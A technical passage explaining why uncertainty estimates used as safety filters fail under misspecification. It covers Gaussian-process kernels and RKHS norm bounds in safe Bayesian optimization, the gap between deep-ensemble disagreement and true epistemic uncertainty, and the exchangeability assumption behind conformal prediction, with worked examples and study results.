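Statisticians have studied whether fitting a prior's parameters works when data are plentiful. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten analysed priors whose smoothness is estimated from the data in 2015. The resulting credible sets have good coverage if the function's fine detail continues the pattern of its coarse detail. Coverage is very poor for some other functions, which look smooth at the resolution of the data but have larger wiggles at finer scales than that pattern suggests. Hadji and Szabó found in 2021 that a slightly modified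 squared exponential kernel with a fitted length scale gives too little uncertainty for a large class of ordinary functions. Widening the sets by a logarithmic factor fixes this under extra conditions. Karvonen and colleagues found a more reassuring result in 2020 for noise-free data and Matérn-type kernels, which describe rougher functions. If the analyst fits only the overall scale, the model at worst becomes overconfident slowly as data accumulate, even when its assumed smoothness is wrong.

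Fitting therefore helps when the measurements cover the region where the filter will operate and are close enough together to show the function's fastest changes. It misleads when measurements are few or come from a part where the function changes slowly. Safe exploration tends to produce measurements from such parts, because the filter forbids measuring in dangerous regions, where the function may change fastest. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) adds that a system with strict safety requirements has no tuning phase, because the measurements for tuning would themselves have to be safe.

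### A bound for one fixed function

The coverage figures above are averages over functions drawn at random from a kernel. An engineer tuning one machine faces a single fixed function and wants a guarantee for that one. The standard theorem provides an interval such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the measurement noise,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x)

for every input x and after every measurement. The multiplier β is the sum of a noise term, which a computer can calculate from the inputs and a limit on the noise, and a number B, which the engineer has to supply. B is an upper limit on the function's RKHS norm.

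RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Each kernel has one, consisting of all functions that can be built by adding up copies of the kernel centred at different inputs, together with the limits of such sums. If f = Σ aᵢ k(·, xᵢ), its squared norm is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

One copy of the squared exponential kernel has norm 1. A function that changes a lot over a short distance has a large norm because building it from copies of the kernel requires large coefficients of opposite sign.

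Without noise, β equals B, as Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) point out in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*. In an RKHS, the value f(x) is the inner product of f with the kernel function centred at x. The prediction μ(x) is the inner product of f with the best approximation to that function from the kernel functions centred at the data points. The error is therefore the inner product of f with the remainder, whose norm is exactly σ(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error is at most ‖f‖σ(x).

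σ(x) is the largest possible error for a function of norm 1, and multiplying it by B gives the bound for the function at hand. The observed values affect neither σ(x) nor β, so a surprising measurement can't widen the interval.

Measurements can show that the norm bound B is too small, but not that it is large enough. Any function that passes through 0 and 1.5 at two points a distance 1 apart has a norm of at least 1.9 if the length scale is 1, and at least 6.1 if it is 4. Its norm could be much larger, because the measurements don't limit how much it varies between them. It can even be infinite. If the true function is a squared exponential kernel with length scale 1, centered at one point, its norm is infinite in the space of any squared exponential kernel whose length scale is √2 or more. An engineer who assumes a length scale of 4 then has no valid B for that function.

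Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper limit. Some give only lower limits, and others describe the norm as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation, which helps intuition but doesn't give a number. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that nobody can currently ensure these methods are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on such an upper limit.

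### Functions just outside the space

Bogunovic and Krause relax the assumption by allowing the true function to differ by up to ε at every input from some function whose norm is at most B. They prove that the interval for this nearby function remains valid if β grows by ε√t/√λ after t measurements.

If the system measures the same input repeatedly, the ordinary σ(x) shrinks roughly as √(λ/t) while the multiplier grows as √t, so the added width approaches ε. The interval therefore stops shrinking once it reaches the size of the possible model error. A filter needs this behaviour, and the sandwich and bagging corrections for ordinary posteriors don't provide it.

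Bogunovic and Krause's main results concern regret, the total shortfall compared with choosing the best option in every round. With a correct model and a commonly used kernel, the average regret per round goes to zero. With misspecification, the bound on total regret over T rounds gains a term of order εT√γ, where γ measures how much T observations can reveal about a function under the kernel. They prove that some loss proportional to εT is unavoidable, using a function that is zero everywhere except at one point, where it equals ε. An algorithm will almost surely never try that point, so it loses ε in every round and observes only zeros.

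The same construction applies to safety when inverted. The function is safely above the limit everywhere except in one narrow dip of depth ε. Measurements outside the dip can't reveal it, so the filter needs a margin that the engineer sets in advance, using knowledge of ε that the data can't supply.

Bogunovic and Krause also have an algorithm that does not need the value of ε. It repeatedly discards options that look poor, using what they call "hallucinated" intervals, which may be invalid. It can discard the best option, but they prove that a nearly best one always remains. That guarantee is enough for choosing advertisements, where losses average out. Fiedler and colleagues object that methods of this kind may try unsafe inputs.

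### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is a filter for experiments that tunes a system by trial and error while avoiding settings that could cause damage. Researchers have used it and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation. Its basic idea is to model the unknown safety limit with a Gaussian process, which *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026) still describes as a common approach.

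Let f(x) be the performance at setting x, and let h be the lowest acceptable performance. The user supplies at least one setting known to be safe and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how steeply f can change. In each round, the algorithm computes the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) for each setting. It adds a new setting to the safe set if, for some setting already in the set, the lower end of the interval minus L times the distance between the two settings is at least h. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, it tries the one with the widest interval, then updates the Gaussian process with the measurement.

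High uncertainty lowers the bottom of the interval and keeps a setting out of the safe set. A silent failure is a trial in which the bottom of the interval was at least h but the real performance was below h.

The guarantee requires a valid β. The older formulas for β often gave intervals so wide that the algorithm couldn't explore at all, and programmers replaced the formulas with a constant, usually 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier implementation that used a proven value.

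### Counting the violations

To find out whether the shortcut matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions with RKHS norm 10 from a squared exponential kernel. For each function they drew 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy measurements and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel and noise level. On average, part of the function lay more than two standard deviations from the predicted mean in 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets. The standard deviation of that count was 3,882, so the failure rate varied widely between functions.

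They next ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a single function, each time with new noise. With β = 2, it tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. With β calculated from the true norm and δ = 1%, it had no violations. With the same formula but a norm of 2.5, a quarter of the true value, it had violations in 1,338 runs. The kernel and its length scale were correct in all three cases.

Fiedler and colleagues chose this function because SafeOpt often failed on it, according to an appendix to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. The choice is legitimate because the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function of the assumed kind, so one counterexample refutes it. But 28.6% is not a typical failure rate. The table gives the results for all 100 functions, each with 10,000 runs. Final performance is scaled from 0% at the safety limit to 100% at the function's maximum.

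| Multiplier | Violations, average | Violations, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm set to 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm set to 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm set to 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

With the norm set to 2.5, the average violation rate is below the 1% the user asked for. A tester who looked only at the average would have passed the filter, even though it fails in more than 13% of runs on one function.

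The table also shows why engineers can't simply choose a very large B. Even with B set to the correct norm, the algorithm never started in 30% of runs, because the intervals were too wide for it to try anything. Doubling B raised this to 68%. Since nobody knows what counts as a large norm for a given machine, an engineer who sees the algorithm stall can't tell whether B is too cautious or about right, and will be tempted to lower it. A tighter error bound would make a cautious B less restrictive, and researchers are still looking for one. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) proposes a new bound for Gaussian noise.

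### A wrong length scale and a wrong family

Fiedler and colleagues also tested the algorithm with a wrong kernel. The functions came from a Matérn kernel, and the algorithm was given their true norm but used the same kernel with a length scale four times too long. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures contradict each other, because the worst function can't have a lower rate than the average. Both figures appear unchanged in the journal version. If either is right, at least one function had violations in more than 9% of runs, against a target of 1%.

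When the length scale was five times too short, both SafeOpt and the repair described below explored less effectively. Fiedler and colleagues mention no violations in this case, as one would expect from a model that overstates its uncertainty.

Using the wrong kernel family seemed to matter much less. When the functions came from a Matérn kernel and the Gaussian process used a squared exponential kernel with the same length scale, performance was essentially the same as with the right kernel. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the length scale matters more than the family. But they compared only performance and published no violation count for this test, so it is weak evidence about safety.

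Zhang and colleagues found the same sensitivity to the length scale. Their safety function came from a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.9, but SafeOpt used a length scale of 2.7. SafeOpt is supposed to cause no violations, but the cumulative share of unsafe trials stayed above 30% for a substantial part of a 50-trial run. The norm limit they gave SafeOpt was correct for the true kernel. By the √2 rule above, the function's norm is infinite under the wrong kernel, so a higher limit would not have restored the guarantee.

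They then added measurement noise and raised the norm limit to ten times the value for the true kernel. With the wrong length scale, SafeOpt met its safety target only when the noise variance was about 0.1 or more. More noise widens the intervals and makes the algorithm more cautious, so a less noisy sensor would have made this system less safe.

### Taking the kernel out of the safety decision

Fiedler and colleagues propose to let the Gaussian process suggest what to try next but give it no say in what is safe. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), needs the Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. After a measurement y at setting x, it adds a setting x′ to the safe set if

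y − E − L d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the settings. The proof takes two steps. The noise is at most E, so f(x) is at least y − E. The function can't fall by more than L d(x, x′) on the way to x′, so f(x′) is at least y − E − L d(x, x′), which is at least h. The starting settings are safe by assumption, so every later trial is safe too. The result holds with certainty and for any kernel, length scale or β.

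LoSBO had no violations on the 100 test functions. It failed to start in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.90%, better than SafeOpt with the correct norm. It can use β = 2 because an overconfident interval now leads to bolder exploration within the safe set, not to unsafe trials.

This method requires L and E to be right. Suppose h = 0, the measurement is 1, E is 0.1 and the engineer sets L = 2. The algorithm then declares everything within a distance of 0.45 safe. If the true slope can reach 4, the performance at that distance could be as low as −0.9. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, so their simulations don't test a wrong L. They argue that engineers understand a maximum slope and can often derive one from physics or a detailed simulation, which they can't do for an RKHS norm.

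Measurements can also show that L is wrong. If measurements at two settings a distance d apart differ by more than L d + 2E, then L or E is too small. LoSBO as published doesn't make this comparison and never removes a setting from the safe set, but an engineer could easily add the check. The check would catch only errors that show up between settings the system has already tried.

LoSBO also has smaller drawbacks. There is no proof that it explores the whole safe region, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect it fails to for some unusual functions. Its noise limit rules out noise that is occasionally very large, such as Gaussian noise. Like SafeOpt, LoSBO works on a grid of settings, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. A variant without the grid keeps the safety guarantee, and Fiedler and colleagues tested it in up to ten dimensions.

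### Tolerating a fixed share of violations

Zhang and colleagues still use the Gaussian process to judge safety but correct it with feedback. Their algorithm, D-SAFE-BOCP, uses online conformal prediction to raise β after an unsafe trial and lower it gradually after safe ones. If unsafe trials accumulate, β becomes infinite and the algorithm returns to the settings the user initially declared safe. Over a planned number of trials, the share of unsafe ones stays below a level α that the user chooses, whatever the function or kernel.

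With the length scale three times too long and α = 30%, it stayed below the limit throughout the 50 trials. It also found settings that reached 97.5% of the best possible value, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt.

This is the only method in this group that adjusts its uncertainty in response to its own failures, but it can do so only after they happen. With α = 10% and 20 trials, the guarantee allows two unsafe trials, and a crash counts the same as a slight shortfall. The method is therefore much better suited to film recommendations, one of the applications Zhang and colleagues tested, than to a drone that would break in its first fall.

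The algorithm also needs to observe exactly whether each trial was safe. For noisy measurements, Zhang and colleagues add a margin and count a trial as unsafe whenever the measurement falls below it. The guarantee then holds only with a chosen probability, and the user must either know a limit on how often large noise occurs or estimate one from a sample of the noise.

### Using a known truth to test a filter

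On a real machine, an engineer sees a wrong interval only at settings the machine has tried, whereas a simulation also reveals wrong intervals that would have caused damage later. Fiedler and colleagues could also repeat the simulation 10,000 times on the same function, which let them distinguish failures caused by unlucky noise from systematic failures of the filter on that function.

Fiedler and colleagues sampled their functions by two methods, using the same kernel and norm. One method produced bumpier functions, on which SafeOpt with the correct norm explored somewhat less well. Neither method matches the distribution of functions found on real machines, so the 3.95% violation rate does not predict the rate for any particular robot.

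A designer can still use such simulations to measure how much kernel error a filter tolerates. They would keep the filter's settings fixed, draw test functions with progressively shorter length scales, and record the violations for the worst function as well as the average. In the example with one observation and an assumed length scale of 4, coverage falls below 90% once the true length scale is less than 3.3. The designer would therefore need to know the length scale to within about a sixth, and a few measurements from the safe region are unlikely to determine it that precisely.

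## Proofs and synthetic tests of what ensemble disagreement measures

A Gaussian process can report too little uncertainty when its kernel is wrong. Neural networks have no kernel for an engineer to choose, so many filters rely on ensemble disagreement instead. This works only if the networks make different errors, and in the earlier icy road example they all made the same one.

### How an ensemble produces a score

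Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles in 2017. The designer trains the same network architecture on the same data several times, often five or ten, and changes only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The runs end with different weights and, the designer hopes, different predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

For numerical predictions, the disagreement is the variance of the members' means. For classification, each member outputs a probability for every class, and the usual measure relies on entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p. Entropy is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. The formula is

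disagreement = H(average of the members' probabilities) − average of the members' entropies

Suppose an ensemble's average probability that a scan shows a tumour is 50%. The entropy of that average is log 2, or 0.69, and the disagreement is this entropy minus the average entropy of the members' individual predictions. If every member predicts 50%, the average entropy is also 0.69, so the disagreement is zero. If half of the members predict 0% and half predict 100%, the average entropy is zero, so the disagreement is 0.69.

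### Why disagreement misses shared bias

Consider one input. Let f be the true average outcome there and σ² the variance of the noise. A trained network predicts m, which depends on the dataset and the seed. Let m̄ be the average of m over all seeds and all datasets that the same process could have produced. The error on a new outcome y is

y − m = (y − f) + (f − m̄) + (m̄ − m)

If we square this and take the average, the cross terms vanish, because the new noise has mean zero and is independent of the training, and m̄ − m averages to zero. This leaves

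expected squared error = σ² + (f − m̄)² + variance of m

The middle term is the squared bias. The variance has two parts:

variance of m = average variance between seeds + variance between datasets

where the last term refers to predictions averaged over seeds. The members of a deep ensemble share one dataset, so their disagreement estimates only the variance between seeds. It can't include the bias, because calculating f − m̄ requires the true value f.

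Suppose five networks predict a stopping distance of about 21 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres between them, but the car needs 20. Each network is wrong by about 1 metre, but the ensemble's uncertainty is only 0.1, so a filter that defers above 0.5 lets the prediction through. A hundred networks would estimate the spread more precisely, but their average would still be about 21.

Shared errors can make up a large part of total error. *Wrong Together* (2026) reports that language models simulating users shared 58% of the variance in their errors.

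### Bias that looks like noise

Many networks also predict the noise variance, s. Training then minimizes the average of

(y − m)²/(2s) + (log s)/2

For a fixed prediction m, the derivative with respect to s is zero when s equals the average of (y − m)². Since y − m is the noise plus the gap f − m, this average is σ² + (f − m)², so the learned noise variance is the true variance plus the squared error of the prediction. In the stopping-distance example, the learned variance would be too large by 1.0, given enough training data to reveal the error. A network that memorizes its training points can instead make s too small, because its errors are smaller on those points than on new ones.

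*JUCAL* (2026) argues that the confusion between misfit and noise disappears if the model is expressive enough. But a more expressive model doesn't remove the bias from regularization that Jiménez and colleagues describe. For example, suppose the true value is 2, and an analyst averages 25 measurements whose noise has standard deviation 1. Across repeated datasets, the average centres on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the analyst halves the average, as a strong penalty on large values would, the result centres on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Early stopping, dropout and penalties on large weights can all reduce spread and add bias in this way.

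Jiménez and colleagues tested the argument on data from a known curve, y = sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)), plus noise with standard deviation x². Below x = 0.4, the curve oscillates about seven and a half times, the data have little noise, and only about 18% of the training inputs fall there. Above 0.4, the curve is smooth but the data are noisy. A good estimate should therefore show mainly epistemic uncertainty below 0.4 and mainly aleatoric uncertainty above it.

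On the left, the deep ensemble failed to fit the oscillations. It estimated low epistemic uncertainty there and far too much aleatoric uncertainty. As Jiménez and colleagues increased the training set from 50 to 100 to 500 points, the epistemic estimate kept falling, even where the predictions were still badly wrong.

They also measured how much of the variance the ensemble captured, by training ten networks on each of 20 fresh datasets. With 100 training points, the average variance across these 200 networks was 0.041, while the variance within a deep ensemble was 0.007. With 500 points, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004. Retraining each member on a resampled copy of the data, the obvious way to add the missing variance between datasets, gave only 0.006 and 0.003.

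The ensemble's average bias was 0.147 with 100 points and 0.100 with 500, while the reported epistemic standard deviation was roughly 0.08 and 0.06. The gap looks modest because these figures are averages over the whole test set, including the part where the curve is easy to learn. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that better knowledge could remove. But disagreement can also be too large, so the estimates are not always lower bounds.

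### A question that the training data can't answer

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which the correct epistemic uncertainty is known exactly. Inputs come from two regions, A and B, and a hidden fair coin, J, comes up 0 or 1. All training inputs lie in region A, where the labels are separate coin flips unrelated to J. The system must then predict a label in region B, where the label equals J.

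The training data contain no information about J, so even after a million examples the correct probability is 50% and the uncertainty is log 2. This uncertainty is all epistemic, because anyone who knew J could predict the label perfectly. A single labelled example from region B would remove it. Collecting more data therefore helps only if the data come from a different region from the training data.

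In a noisy version, the label in region B equals J only 90% of the time. Of the total uncertainty of 0.693, 0.325 is now aleatoric and 0.368 is epistemic. Young also allows a small share of the training data to come from region B. If the expected number of region B examples is below about 0.8, at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains, no matter how many examples come from region A.

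More data can increase the true epistemic uncertainty. Young proves this for a Gaussian process whose scale outside the training region is unknown and has no effect on the data inside it. In one test, the uncertainty rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 as the dataset grew from 2 to 32 points. With little data, the predictions are near zero for every candidate scale. More data move them away from zero by amounts that depend on the scale, so they differ more.

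### When the members converge on the same answer

Young then proves that an ensemble's disagreement can fall to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. The theorem covers networks trained across many simulated versions of a problem, which learn to output the correct Bayesian prediction for each dataset they receive. It assumes that the network can represent that prediction, that no other prediction scores as well on average, and that enough training brings the network close to it from almost any seed. It also assumes that the disagreement measure is bounded, continuous, and zero when all members are identical.

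The proof is that, with enough training, all members approach the same prediction, so their disagreement approaches zero. But training doesn't change the true epistemic uncertainty, which depends only on the problem. In the two-region example, half the members of an ensemble that represented the uncertainty correctly would predict 10% and half would predict 90%. Training instead drives every member to 50%, because that prediction has the best expected score.

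Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy version and repeated the experiment ten times. As training increased 3,000-fold, the average disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, while the correct value stayed at 0.368.

The members' 50% predictions are the best possible in this case, and their total entropy is as high as it can be. A filter that thresholds total entropy would defer, whereas one that thresholds disagreement would let the system act even though both outcomes are equally likely. Designers may prefer disagreement because it doesn't trigger on harmless noise, but here it also misses uncertainty that matters. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem in simulations without systematic shared errors, where disagreement alone caught fewer mistakes than entropy for the same number of human reviews.

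### When disagreement comes from the starting weights

Another of Young's theorems has a setting closer to that of an ordinary deep ensemble, which is trained once on one dataset. It assumes a linear model with more weights than data points, noise-free data, and gradient descent in very small steps until the model fits the data exactly. The starting weights are random with standard deviation α.

Gradient descent changes the weights only along directions that appear in the training inputs. In all other directions, each member keeps its random starting values. Let r be the length of the part of a new input that lies in those other directions. The variance between the members' predictions is then

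α² r²

If the true weights came from a distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct posterior variance is τ² r², so the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². Initializing the weights with a standard deviation α of τ/10 makes the ensemble's standard deviation ten times too small, and using 10τ makes it ten times too large. In Young's experiments, which used 60 weights and 20 data points, ensembles of 256 members matched the formula with a median error of 1.9% and gave the correct variance only when α equaled τ.

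In this theorem, the correct variance and the ensemble's variance both contain r², so the ensemble ranks inputs correctly and only the scale is wrong. Young's conclusion that disagreement reflects the training procedure and not the true uncertainty is therefore a little too harsh. An engineer with some labelled unfamiliar inputs could correct the scale. The ranking can also be wrong if the true weights vary more in some directions than in others, because the starting weights usually don't reflect this.

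Neither theorem covers a deep nonlinear network whose training stops early. Young suggests that real ensembles fall between the two cases, but doesn't prove it.

### The case for deep ensembles

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, defend ensembles on frequentist grounds. They start with the bootstrap, which retrains the model many times, each time with new random weights on the training examples. They prove that, with enough data, the disagreement among the retrained models matches the Bayesian epistemic uncertainty. The proof assumes that the model is correctly specified and that the data determine its parameters uniquely.

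They then split the bootstrap estimate into a part due to seeds and a part due to reweighting the data. A deep ensemble estimates only the part due to seeds. Jain and Bates measured how much this leaves out on four classification tasks. The last column of the table is an approximation calculated from their two ratios.

| Task | Training examples | Reweighting part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble relative to seed part | Deep ensemble's share of the total |
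|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 88% |
| ImageNet (photos) | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 | 71% |
| AG News (articles) | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 64% |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 51% |

The ensembles therefore captured most of the estimated uncertainty on the three larger tasks and about half on the small medical one. They ranked individual cases in nearly the same order as the seed part of the bootstrap, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Ranking matters more than scale for a filter, because an engineer can adjust the threshold to fit the scale.

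These shares are much higher than in the synthetic test by Jiménez and colleagues, where a deep ensemble captured only 17% to 31% of the variance. The two studies used different tasks and different standards of comparison. Jiménez and colleagues drew fresh datasets from a known process, whereas Jain and Bates could only reweight the examples they had. Resampling also missed most of the variance in the synthetic test, so the bootstrap totals in the table may be too small.

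The more serious limit is that the result assumes a correctly specified model. Both parts of the bootstrap estimate measure variance, so even an ensemble that captured all of the variance would miss any bias its members share. Jain and Bates acknowledge that this assumption can look doubtful for deep networks. Their result is a good reason to trust ensembles on inputs where bias is small, but it doesn't provide a way to identify those inputs.

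### Larger networks that disagree less

Jain and Bates suggest that practitioners may gain more from training a bigger ensemble than from collecting more data. A bigger ensemble makes the average prediction more stable, but it is easy to mistake that stability for low epistemic uncertainty. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) demonstrated this by treating whole ensembles as the members of a larger one. If the predictions of individual networks vary independently with variance v, the average of M networks has variance v/M. As M grows, these averages converge even on inputs where the individual networks still disagree.

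Kirsch compared ten groups of networks on a regression with four training points, increasing the size of each group from 1 to 64. As the groups grew, they disagreed less with each other, even far from the data. Kirsch then trained 24 image networks on CIFAR-10 and compared them singly, in pairs, and so on up to two groups of twelve. Larger groups again disagreed less with each other about pictures of house numbers, which none of the networks had seen in training.

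Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble because it averages the outputs of many internal units, so engineers who combine wide networks may be building ensembles of ensembles unintentionally. In support of this, the members of ensembles of wider networks disagreed less on both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch also extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network by masking some of its weights, and these disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks.

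Kirsch says this doesn't prove the hypothesis, and some of the results are less worrying. On the digit task, the wider ensembles were slightly better at separating digits from clothing, but all their scores were lower, so a filter with a fixed threshold would let more clothing through. An engineer who upgrades to a larger network should therefore recalculate the threshold.

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found a case in which the ranking also fails. They trained ensembles of ten networks, varying network size and the amount of data. In theory, large networks trained on little data should disagree most, since many different functions fit the data. On CIFAR-10, these ensembles instead disagreed unusually little. Their disagreement was worse than random guessing at distinguishing images of house numbers from ordinary test images, so they tended to disagree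 less about the unfamiliar images.

For a given dataset, the large networks were somewhat more accurate than the small ones, so the problem could not be seen from their accuracy. Detection worked well for large networks trained on plenty of data. But it was also worse than random for small networks trained on plenty of data, which Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain. Increasing only the network size or only the dataset size is therefore not a reliable fix.

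### Graph networks that smooth away their differences

A graph neural network makes predictions about connected items, such as road segments or molecules, by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring items. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets and found that the members barely disagreed on any of them.

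The clearest failure was on a road network, where the task was to estimate traffic speeds at places without measurements. The table compares the ensemble with a baseline that predicts the same bell curve everywhere and with a Gaussian process designed for graphs. The log loss penalizes a model for giving a low probability to what happened.

| Method | Typical error in speed | Log loss (lower is better) |
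|---|---|---|
| Same prediction everywhere | 16.4 | 1.37 |
| Single graph network | 13.5 | 2.51 |
| Ensemble of five | 13.6 | 2.39 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 11.1 | 0.98 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the baseline, but it was so overconfident that its log loss was far worse. The Gaussian process's uncertainty grew with distance from the measured places, while the ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at the measured places.

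Vieira and colleagues averaged the ensemble members' weights into one network, which generally performed worse than a single member. The members had therefore learned different weights that compute nearly the same function.

They explain this with a theorem about predictions for individual nodes. It assumes that the members fit the labelled nodes closely and that their predictions change little between neighbours on average. They measure the change by the Dirichlet energy, which for a simple graph is the sum of the squared differences across all connections. If the fit is exact, then

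total variance between members ≤ (E − E_min)/λ

where E is the limit on the average energy of the predictions, E_min is the least energy with which any prediction can fit the labels, and λ measures how well the labelled nodes are connected to the rest.

Suppose a graph has one unlabelled node between two labelled ones. The members agree at both labelled nodes, so a member's deviation of δ from the ensemble's average at the middle node has energy 2δ², and λ is 2. If the spare energy E − E_min is 0.02, the variance is at most 0.01, so the members' standard deviation is at most 0.1. This bound doesn't depend on the true value at the middle node. If that value is 1.0 away from the average prediction, the members are all wrong by about 1.0, even though their standard deviation is at most 0.1.

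Vieira and colleagues can't guarantee that a trained network has little spare energy, though the smoothing in common graph networks makes it plausible. The bound also doesn't explain why a Bayesian version of the same kind of network achieved a log loss of 1.32 on the road data, slightly better than the baseline. Low disagreement isn't a failure in itself, because ensemble members should agree when they are right, and the ensembles did beat the trivial baseline on the other datasets. The road data are a stronger warning because the measured errors were much larger than the ensemble's uncertainty implied.

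### Airflow simulations with known answers

Engineering simulations are a useful test because they have no measurement noise, so every error comes from the network. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the air pressure and friction on a car's surface, using only cars with sloping fastback rears. On new fastbacks, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the simulated value 68% of the time. After the team multiplied the standard deviations by factors between 2.6 and 3.4, fitted on separate fastbacks, coverage rose to 95%.

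The correction also worked surprisingly well on estate cars, a body shape missing from the training data, where coverage was 94.7%. But coverage averages over all points and quantities, and for pressure alone, the error grew by 35% from fastbacks to estate cars while the ensemble's spread grew by only 11%. Multiplying the spread by a constant can't correct for error that grows faster than spread. Even the largest of these factors would raise the stopping-distance ensemble's spread only from 0.1 to 0.34, still too small for an error of 1.0. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a larger mismatch for a robot world model, where even independently trained members were 5.2 times overconfident.

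Engineers usually need the car's total drag, which adds up pressure and friction over the whole surface. Tangsali and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the predicted uncertainty and the actual error for total drag. They note that if the drag predictions share a bias, no score that varies from car to car can rank that part of the error.

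## Safety guarantees and the assumptions they need

An ensemble's disagreement doesn't guarantee any limit on how often the system will be wrong when it acts, but some other methods have theorems that limit the errors. The guarantee for conformal prediction holds for any model, however wrong, as long as the calibration data represent the cases the system will handle. A Bayesian bound on harm holds only if the truth is among the hypotheses considered, which is harder to check. The same condition applies to the guarantee for a robot that defers because it is unsure what people want.

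### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into an interval for its next prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction, the most widely used version. The analyst trains the model on one part of the data and keeps n other cases for calibration. Each calibration case gets a score that is large when the model is badly wrong, such as the absolute error. For a target error rate α, the analyst sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin q. The interval for a new case contains every value whose score would be at most q.

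Suppose a model predicts stopping distances, and its errors on nine calibration cars are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.3 metres. For a target error rate of 20%, q is the eighth smallest error (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 1.4 metres. If the model predicts 20 metres for a tenth car, the interval runs from 18.6 to 21.4 metres.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) explains why this works. If the tenth car is exchangeable with the other nine, meaning that every order of the ten cars is equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. The interval contains the truth when the rank is 8 or lower, which happens with 80% probability.

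This argument does not assume that the model is correct. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to y = x², the 95% margin is about 0.58 with plenty of calibration data, so the interval runs from −0.25 to 0.92 at every input. It contains 95% of new outcomes from the training range even though the line is wrong. At the edge of that range, x = 1, it contains only about 21%. The model's own interval contained 31% there, but calibration narrowed it because it was slightly too wide on average.

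The 80% coverage in the stopping-distance example is also an average over possible calibration sets. With nine cases per set, coverage has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across sets. With 500 cases and a 90% target, this falls to 1.3 points.

Exchangeability is the assumption that fails at deployment. If the tenth car is on the icy road from the earlier example and needs 35 metres, its error is 15 metres and is certain to rank highest. The interval is still 18.6 to 21.4, because it depends only on the old errors and the model's output, so nobody can see the failure until the car has stopped.

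A change in the mix of easy and hard cases is enough to break the guarantee, even if the system meets no new kind of case. Suppose the intervals contain the truth for 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. If 20% of the calibration cases are hard, average coverage is 90%. If 60% of the deployment cases are hard, it falls to 80%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) proposes weighting the calibration data to match the new mix. Gibbs and Candès describe a similar repair by Tibshirani and colleagues for changes in the inputs. That repair needs an accurate estimate of how much more common each input has become, and it works only if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, which is not the case when there is unobserved ice.

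### An average can hide a dangerous group

Even when the data are exchangeable, the guarantee, like calibration, holds only on average across cases. Suppose 95% of a hospital's patients have a common form of a disease and 5% have a rare form. If the intervals contain the true value for 94% of patients with the common form and 14% of those with the rare form, overall coverage is 90%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee.

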